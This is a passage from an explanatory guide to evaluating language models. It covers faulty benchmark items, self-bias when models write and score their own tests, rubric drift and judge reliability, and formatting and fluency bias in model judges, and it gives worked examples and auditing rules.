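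Missing information is harder to spot. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a biology task that asks for the correlation between gene length and expression, but the reference program first applies a filter that the instruction doesn't mention. Five models together found 20 of 24 faults that experts had corrected in such tasks, but the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 13. These figures do not count false alarms. Some questions have no answer, such as medical calculations that the patient's record does not support. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests changing the answer key for these to "not available" instead of deleting the question, since a good model should notice the gap.

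A model can also fail a sound question because a program marks its answer wrongly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a review of 100 school mathematics problems, of which about 30 were invalid. Of those, about one had a wrong answer key, one was ambiguous, and the rest had marking faults. OpenAI's o1 flagged invalid questions with 98% precision, so a model can save people a lot of reading.

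*KLEAR* (2026) tells the auditing model to solve each question without relying on the proposed answer, then classify every option as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A question fails if two options are correct or if the wording makes any option ambiguous. Withholding the proposed answer until the model has given its own would be safer.

### How a test can favour its generator

A set of questions can also favour the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which these models know less well than major languages. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations.

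The team converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined self-bias as

bias = (rank the model gives itself) − (average rank its peers give it)

A negative value means that a model ranks itself higher than its peers do. The average ranks in each row of the table add up to less than 6 because tied translations share the better rank.

| Test written and scored by | Rank of Gemini's translations | Rank of GPT's translations | Rank of Claude's translations |
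|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked itself first. Claude came last on both of the other tests, and its self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. Among the individual languages, the only exception was Gemini on Kurdish, with a self-bias of practically zero.

To separate writing from scoring, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality unrelated to the three models. In a third set-up, the models only scored translations of human-written texts.

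| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes and scores the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Scores translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Self-bias grew for all three models when the model that wrote the test also scored it, so a judge's preference for its own answers adds to any advantage from the questions. It is less clear that writing the test makes a judge more biased. For Gemini and GPT, the bias was largest when people had written the texts, though this comparison is only rough because the texts differed.

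### Why the author has an advantage

Xu and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that a model avoids writing texts it cannot translate well. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text and a reference translation together. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without a translation, the error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49, which suggests that it had written easier texts when it also had to translate them. For Claude, the score rose only from 3.89 to 4.07.

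The second cause is each model's own writing habits, which remained when it wrote only the source text. In languages they know less well, the models reused a few patterns, and each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Heavy repetition affected 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation left out the repetition. But none of Claude's texts were heavily repetitive, and Claude's self-bias was the largest when it both wrote and scored the test, so repetition cannot fully explain the bias.

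More varied texts reduced self-bias in some cases. From each model's 200 texts, the team picked the 50 least similar to one another and the 50 most similar. With MetricX-QE scoring, the varied texts reduced self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also did the scoring, the bias fell less for Claude, from −0.685 to −0.600, and did not clearly change for GPT.

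These results may not carry over to most tests. With chatbot questions in English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT's stayed at about −0.2 in both languages. The paper's baseline is also weak, because each model has only two peers and they are biased too. A peer that ranks itself too high pushes its rivals down, so part of Claude's −0.550 may come from favouritism by Gemini and GPT. Such bias matters most when the models are close in quality. The same three models ranked weaker open models consistently, except that GPT-4.1 leaned towards Qwen3-32B.

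### Wrong keys as a source of bias

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's results on the test it wrote with its results on a human-written test, instead of with other models' judgements. For each test, the calculation divides the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which corrects for how hard the test is. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-written test. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 66% on the human-written test, where they average 60%. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.10, so the self-bias is 0.15.

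Across seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The team then looked for its source by changing one part of the test at a time:

- **Wrong labels.** The model supplied the answer key for human-written questions. This accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.
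- **Choice of subject.** OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, reworded the model's questions and answered them afresh. This accounted for 18% and 11%.
- **Style.** The model reworded human-written questions, which kept their original key. This accounted for 15% and 9%.

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum (0.137) is larger than the measured self-bias (0.103), so the effects overlap, but their order by size is clear. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, and its wrong answer is then counted as correct.

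This fits with the translation results better than it first appears, because the translation test was scored without an answer key. Wrong keys therefore could not help the author, leaving only the effect of the texts themselves. For a test with fixed answers, the key is the first thing to check.

SILENCER reduces the bias in four steps. The generators pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing one another's answers. SILENCER then combines their tests, giving more weight to generators whose tests give the models scores similar to those from the combined test, and repeats the calculation until the weights converge. In mathematics, the first three steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights brought it down to 0.022, and using the adjusted weights instead brought it down to 0.014.

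Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling. If five generators each write a fifth of the questions, a model can have an advantage as author on only a fifth of the test. Revising the keys had a small effect, probably because it corrected few of them, raising average label accuracy from 87.7% to 89.2%. The whole method uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Yuan and colleagues tested no model more recent than early 2025.

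A generated benchmark can agree closely with an established one and still favour the model that wrote it. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes the generation method that SILENCER builds on, reports a correlation of 0.969 between its generated benchmark and the human-written MMLU-Pro across 21 models. With that many models, one that scores a few points too high on its own test hardly changes the correlation.

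### What newer models show

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of models ranking higher on questions they wrote. A generator model writes pairs of conversations and plants a flaw in one conversation in each pair. The evaluated models must say which conversation is worse, where the flaw is and what kind it is. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 models when it wrote the pairs and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

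The second set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but both models moved in the expected direction. A separate model had checked that each flaw was present, so wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation. A model that generates questions may instead agree with its own idea of what counts as, say, an evasive answer.

Several other studies found little or no advantage. For *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version numbers, Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed questions. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to set the answer key. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.0% on its own family's questions and 83.9% on the others, while GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher on its own family's. With only 60 questions from a model's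 own family and 120 from the others, the 95% margin of error on such a gap is about 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) isolates style by having GPT 5.3 rewrite patient records that Kimi K2.5 had first written from the same clinical facts. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and GPT did worse on its own version. *DevBench* (2026) found no significant family advantage in programming tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found no systematic family advantage with four generators of about the same age. These results suggest that an independent answer key removes much of the problem, but they do not show that a new test will be free of it.

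Comparing a model's score on its own questions with its score on other models' questions can also mislead, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on the computer science questions it had written than on those written by other model families. But the whole group of models averaged 85.7% on Claude's questions and about 88.7% on the rest, so about three of the nine points reflect harder questions rather than anything particular to Claude.

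### Auditing a set of questions

An audit starts with people solving a random sample of the questions without seeing the key. Each generator needs its own sample, and about 200 questions is a reasonable size. Generators differ in how often their questions are faulty. In *BenchBench*, the share of questions that failed the automatic checks ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Two people should answer each question independently and note anything missing or ambiguous before comparing their answers with the key. If 6 of 200 questions are faulty, the rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Every question on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key is also worth reading, but these questions should stay out of the estimate because they are not a random sample.

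The next step is to have at least three models write tests and to give every test to all of them. The models should write from the same source material and instructions, as in *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 wrote new questions from 100 of the texts that Qwen-Plus had used. An exact-match program or a judge from outside the group should score the answers. The scores below are invented.

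| Evaluated model | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 68% | 74% |
| B | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| C | 74% | 64% | 70% |

Model A scores 84% on its own test and an average of 71% on the others, a gap of 13 points. But its test is also easier for B and C. To correct for this, compare A with the other models on each test:

1. On its own test, A leads the average of B and C by 84 − 75 = 9 points.
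2. On B's test it leads C by 4 points, and on C's test it leads B by 2, an average of 3. The author of each test stays out of this comparison because its own score may be too high.
3. The advantage is 9 − 3 = 6 points.

The same calculation gives zero for both B and C, although B's raw gap is −8 points. Resampling the questions, keeping related ones together, gives a margin of error for each figure.

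If an advantage is larger than its margin, the team should first read the questions that the model that wrote them passed and most other models failed, since these are likely to include wrong answer keys. If correcting the keys does not remove the advantage, the team can replace that model with one it is not evaluating. If every strong candidate is also being evaluated, the team can reduce the advantage by pooling questions from several models, and can show how much remains by publishing each model's score with and without its own family's questions.

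## Writing a rubric and keeping its meaning fixed

Even with sound questions, a score is hard to interpret if the rubric changes meaning between the first answer and the last. *Rubric drift* can refer to three problems. People may change their criteria as they read more answers, which is *criteria drift*. The judge may depart from the written criteria even though nobody has changed them. Someone may also replace the judge or change its instructions, which is *judge drift* and needs separate checks.

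### How people's criteria change

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool that helps write automatic checks. They used it to check outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. GPT-4 proposed criteria and wrote several versions of a check for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the version of each check that best matched their marks.

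Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output containing one that wasn't. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

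All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. GPT-4 wrote both participants the same check, which looked for the symbol in the output, so the check matched only the second participant's grades.

Neither participant could easily have prevented this by thinking harder at the start. A criterion can have two readings that nobody notices until an output satisfies only one. Some limits also depend on what the model produces. For example, one participant wanted to see the spread of output lengths before deciding which were too long. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria permanently, because a new model or prompt can bring new kinds of fault. They compare the process to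 teachers adjusting a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes.

The study had nine people spend at most 40 minutes each on one task, so it cannot show how often criteria change in longer projects. The two models are old, but the finding is about people, so newer models do not make it obsolete. It also applies less to some criteria, such as a limit of three entities per tweet, which can stay fixed from the start.

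### Why old answers need new scores

Suppose the team in the leap-year example first requires an answer to give the right figure and correct the false assumption, but later accepts the figure alone. The team has 100 answers from an old model and 100 from a new one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Figure and correction | Figure only | Wrong figure | Score, strict rubric | Score, loose rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
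| Old model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| New model | 65 | 10 | 25 | 65% | 75% |

If the team scored the old model before the revision and the new one after it, the score rises from 60% to 75%. But the new model is only 5 points better under the strict rubric, and 5 points worse under the loose one. The apparent gain has two parts:

75 − 60 = (75 − 80) + (80 − 60) = −5 + 20

The −5 is the difference between the models under the loose rubric, and the 20 is the effect of the revision on the old answers. The team can separate the two only by rescoring the old answers. A standard correction would not work, because the revision adds 20 points to the old model's score but only 10 to the new one's.

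Human labels need the same treatment. If people labelled the old model's answers under the strict rubric, a judge that followed the loose rubric perfectly would seem to make 20 mistakes.

Revising a rubric can also favour some models over others. If the team reads only one model's answers while revising, the rubric will describe that model's faults in detail and may miss other models' faults. Reading answers from every evaluated model, with the names hidden, is safer.

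### Whether verdicts follow the wording

A fixed rubric helps only if the judge's verdicts depend on it. One way to check is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict reverses too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tried this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Gemma-7b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the judge.

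| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Bagaria and colleagues count everything outside the first row as a failure, which probably makes the judge look worse than it was. An answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that only recommends rest meets neither "advises the patient to call an ambulance" nor the reversed version, "advises the patient not to call an ambulance", so "not met" is the right verdict both times. The only clear contradiction is a verdict of "met" both times, which was rare.

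Their second experiment is better evidence against this judge. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge graded both answers correctly in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and reversed the two verdicts in 17.8%. Overall, it passed about 59% of the answers meant to pass and 40% of those meant to fail, which is not far from guessing. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

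They also found that a simple classifier could often predict the verdict from the criterion alone. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even a perfect judge would fail most answers on a very demanding criterion, and a classifier could learn that from the wording.

All four models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges do much better at a related task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled yes-or-no criteria for long research reports and records of coding work. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on criteria the output did not meet, so guessing scores 50%.

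| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B is only slightly larger than the judge in the reversal experiment, so the poor results there may be due more to that judge's age than its size. In most of the remaining errors, the judge either accepted an output that met only part of a criterion or added a requirement that was not in the rubric. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports.

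### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran a reversal test on newer judges in November 2026. They kept the criteria and reversed only the numbers, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent". To compare the two sets of scores, they converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale:

converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − s

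On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 1 becomes 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score as before. But judges sometimes change their scores even when nothing has changed, so the team also ran the original rubric a second time. Their measure is

Δ = A_repeat − A_reversed

where A_repeat is the share of scores that stay the same in the repeat run and A_reversed is the share that stay the same after the reversal and conversion.

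The repeat run greatly changes how the judges compare. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B kept 97.7% of its scores when rerun with the original rubric and 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%, while GPT-4o-mini fell 25. GPT-5.4 had a larger drop of 15.5 points on MT-Bench with a ten-point scale. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop (Δ) was above zero in 34 of 35 cases.

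For six of the seven judges, the reversal had the smallest effect on scores for a summary's consistency with its source, and the largest on scores for coherence or relevance. This suggests that judges follow a criterion more reliably when they can check the answer against something. The seventh judge, GPT-5.4, had its largest drop on consistency, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

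Many rubrics have the judge score several criteria and then give an overall verdict, which may not follow from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured the connection on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compared two answers to each request on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The team converted all six choices to numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted this equation:

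oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict in comparison i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the five criterion scores, the βs are weights that stay the same for every comparison, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the scores do not explain. The share that they do explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the verdict that the equation predicts and ō is the average verdict. If R² is 1, the criterion scores determine the verdict completely. If it is 0, they predict it no better than the average does. A second version of the equation adds squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact, and the team used the higher R² of the two.

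| Judge | Share of the verdict unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they receive. Their figures probably overstate the problem. The judge was instructed to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request, but the equation uses the same weights for every request, so it counts some of this permitted variation as unexplained. In the runs without reasoning, the team's program also recorded a tie for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments because it failed to extract a score. This almost never happened with GPT-4o-mini, so its figure of 26.2% is easier to trust.

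A high R² would not prove that the judge had used the criteria properly either, because the judge could pick a winner first and then choose criterion scores to match. The criteria overlapped heavily in this study, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. The rubric may have contributed, since its entries for both correctness and conciseness included a statement that short answers typically score higher. The newest of the four judges dates from early 2025. Kim and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested newer judges, but neither group measured how an overall verdict relates to separate criterion scores.

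### Rubrics that models write

A model can write the rubric too. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes GER-Eval, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote criteria for four kinds of text and then used them to score texts. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria for each kind, and most of these matched criteria that people had used on the same data.

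Models applying the same sensible-looking criterion did not always give similar scores. When the five models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was between −0.02 and 0.19. Agreement on GPT-4o's criterion for accuracy, which sounds clear, was only 0.16 for those summaries.

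Having people write the rubric would probably not have solved this. When the models used human-written criteria to score the biomedical summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue. The models may have known too little about the subject.

Siro and colleagues also conclude that models apply their own rubrics more consistently than human-written ones, but their results do not clearly support this. They correlated each model's scores with and without examples in the prompt. The correlation was higher with the model's own rubric in nine of 20 combinations of model and dataset, higher with the human-written rubric in nine, and equal in two. All five models date from 2024.

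A judge may give more consistent verdicts if it writes a rubric before it sees any pair of answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. The share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

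These are relative reductions, so a 16.1% reduction would bring Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of contradicting itself on closely matched pairs from 25% without a rubric to about 21%. The judges in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

### Turning a vague criterion into checkable ones

Suppose that a rubric contains the criterion "The answer deals properly with the false assumption." One judge might accept the bare figure of 28 days, and another might expect an explanation of leap years. For the question about February 1900, now with the Gregorian calendar specified, the team could replace it with three items:

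1. The answer gives 28 days as its final figure.
2. The answer makes clear that 1900 was not a leap year. Any wording counts, and no explanation of the rule is necessary.
3. The answer says that 1900 was a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. This is a fault, so "met" lowers the score.

The second sentence of item 2 is meant to keep the judge from adding requirements, one of the two common errors Peng and colleagues found. Before testing their judges, they removed about 6% of the original criteria because people could not label them reliably. Some depended on taste, some combined several conditions, and some needed information the judge did not have. For example, a judge cannot check whether an answer uses the "most up-to-date" information unless the rubric gives a date or a source.

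*Rubricon* (2026), which describes a way to generate rubrics automatically, gives two useful tests for a new criterion. The first is whether an answer could meet it and still be wrong about the main question. This is true of Item 1, so meeting it should not be enough to pass. The second is whether a good answer could fail it by taking a different route. If a criterion required the rule about century years, for example, an answer that instead pointed to a calendar from 1900 would fail.

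Items 1 and 2 should stay separate. Under the judging instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an item with several requirements is met only if the answer meets all of them. If the two items were combined, an answer with the wrong figure and an answer without the correction would both fail, and the result would not show which requirement the answer had missed.

Item 3 needs its explanation because a judge may take "met" to mean that the answer is good. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, addresses this in several paragraphs of its judging instructions. The judge must decide only whether the answer contains the fault, even if the criterion also describes what a good answer would do.

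### What yes-or-no items lose

The table shows how four invented answers score on the three items. An answer earns one point for meeting item 1, one for meeting item 2, and one for avoiding the fault in item 3.

| Answer | Right figure | Makes the correction | Avoids the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "28 days, because 1900 was not a leap year." | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| A page of calendar history, with the same sentence at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
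| "28 days." | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| "1900 was not a leap year, so 29 days." | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The first two answers get full marks, although most readers would find the first much more useful. The last two also have equal totals but different faults. The test measures whether a model corrects a false assumption, which the bare "28 days" doesn't do, while the last answer makes the correction but gets the arithmetic wrong. Reporting each item separately shows this difference, but it doesn't distinguish the first two answers.

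Yes-or-no items also turn matters of degree into cut-offs. If every entity in an output must be a proper noun, an output with two proper nouns out of three fails just like an output with none. Changing "every" to "most", as two of Shankar's participants wanted, moves the cut-off, but outputs on the same side of it still get the same grade however much they differ.

Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people can reproduce them more easily than scores on a scale. A reasonable compromise is to use yes-or-no items for facts and add one graded score for clarity, reported separately. A team can check the rubric for gaps by showing people pairs of answers with identical results on every item. If people consistently prefer one answer in a pair, the rubric is missing something that matters to them.

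### Rules for versions, rescoring and reversal tests

The numbers of answers in these rules are rules of thumb.

1. Settle the wording on pilot answers. Read about 50 answers from all the evaluated models, revise the rubric until new answers stop prompting changes, and then score a fresh set.
2. Give every version a number. Save the exact wording, the scale, any examples, the full instructions to the judge, the name and version of the judge model, and the reason for the change. Even a small clarification needs a new number, because it may change verdicts.
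3. Keep every answer, and rescore all of them after a revision. Have people relabel any answers that serve as a check on the judge. Never combine scores from two versions in one average or one chart.
4. If there are too many answers to rescore, estimate the effect of the revision from a random sample for each evaluated model. Let u be the share of answers that change from fail to pass, d the share that change from pass to fail, and n the size of the sample. The score shifts by u − d, with a standard error of √((u + d − (u − d)²) / n). In an invented sample of 200, 30 answers change to a pass and 4 to a fail. The shift is 13 points, with a 95% margin of about 5.4.
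5. Judge one criterion at a time if the answers are long. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into one request about a coding record, every judge they tried became less accurate, often by more than ten points. For research reports the effect was small.
6. Test each important criterion by negating it. The negation of "makes clear that 1900 was not a leap year" is "does not make clear that 1900 was not a leap year". "Says that 1900 was a leap year" is only an opposite, and a bare "28 days" meets neither it nor the original. Have a person confirm that every answer in the test meets exactly one of the two versions.
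7. Run the original criterion twice and the negated one once, on about 200 answers. In an invented example, the repeat run gives the same verdict on 96% of answers, and the negated criterion gives the opposite verdict, as it should, on 88%. The negation therefore costs 8 points. Read the answers for which the judge said "met" both times or "not met" both times, to see which part of the wording caused trouble.
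8. Change the answers as well, because a judge may fail the negation test only by misreading a double negative. Take 50 answers that meet the criterion and edit each one just enough to violate it. If the judge still passes many of the edited answers, rewrite the criterion or try another judge.
9. For a graded score, reverse the numbers instead and convert the results back. If the drop is large, averaging the two directions may help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases than a single run did, but the gains were small and it doubles the cost.

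## Testing whether the judge rewards fluency over correctness

A judge with a clear rubric can still show fluency bias, passing a wrong answer because it reads well. The bias doesn't average out over many questions, because it consistently raises the scores of the models that write most smoothly.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and praised the writing when they explained their choice. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) described a similar problem in judges that compare how well models have been aligned. Both studies used judges that are now old, and newer judges resist some of these cues much better than they resist others.

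### What "style" can mean

Studies use "style" to mean at least five different features of an answer, and they often change several at once. To find out which feature affects the judge's decision, a test has to change one and hold the others fixed.

| Feature | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, word choice and the flow of the sentences | Claims, length, layout and certainty |
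| Length | The number of words | Claims and layout |
| Formatting | Headings, bullet points and bold type | The wording |
| Confident tone | "It is certain that" in place of "it may be that" | The claim that follows |
| Cited authority | A mention of a study, expert or institution | The claim it is meant to support |

The last two features, confidence and references, are partly content. A confident answer claims more than a hedged one, and a reader can check a real reference. These features are surface cues only when the confidence is unjustified or the reference is false or irrelevant.

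Judges can respond differently to elaboration and filler, though both make an answer longer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content but marked down answers padded with obvious filler. A judge that ignores padding may therefore still reward elaboration that only sounds informative. Weaker judges may also reward filler. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the measured bias towards a generic padding text was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

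### Formatting and length when the content is equal

Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a different study from the 2024 paper on Scott's pi with the same title, compared five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. In another 50 pairs, it made one answer longer in a way that was meant to add no facts. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

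| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers, but −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The larger positive figures are less likely to be chance. All five judges did take completeness into account, each choosing the full answer over a cut-down version of it in at least 88% of 25 pairs.

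Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04, but measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Order still mattered when the answers differed. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 3% of pairs ties when asked once about each. Asking in both orders and recording conflicting verdicts as ties raised the share of ties to 14%.

The judges' preference for markdown would not be a fault if human readers shared it. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough. The judges' preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown in mathematics, where layout may help the reader, but Claude had no overall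 preference in creative writing.

Because these pairs contain no wrong answers, they can't show whether formatting can make a wrong answer win. They do show that formatting can determine which of two equally good answers the judge prefers, which matters when rankings are close.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

For that, researchers attach the attractive feature to the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them. It added a feature such as a citation to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then threw out pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The resulting test, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and 18 judges. Its main measure is

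sensitivity = (verdicts right before the rewriting and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before it)

The measure counts only verdicts that were right at first, so it leaves out pairs the judge got wrong for lack of knowledge. The results for five of the judges are below.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Cited authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
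| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% |

Some of these reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The sensitivity figures therefore make the better judges look more biased than they are.

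All 18 judges date from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer judges in October 2026. For the tests of formatting, confident tone and cited authority, Llama 3.3 70B added the feature to wrong answers and gave correct answers the opposite treatment, such as hedged wording. The pairs that tested length came from an earlier study. Each figure is the share of 500 pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

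| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% |

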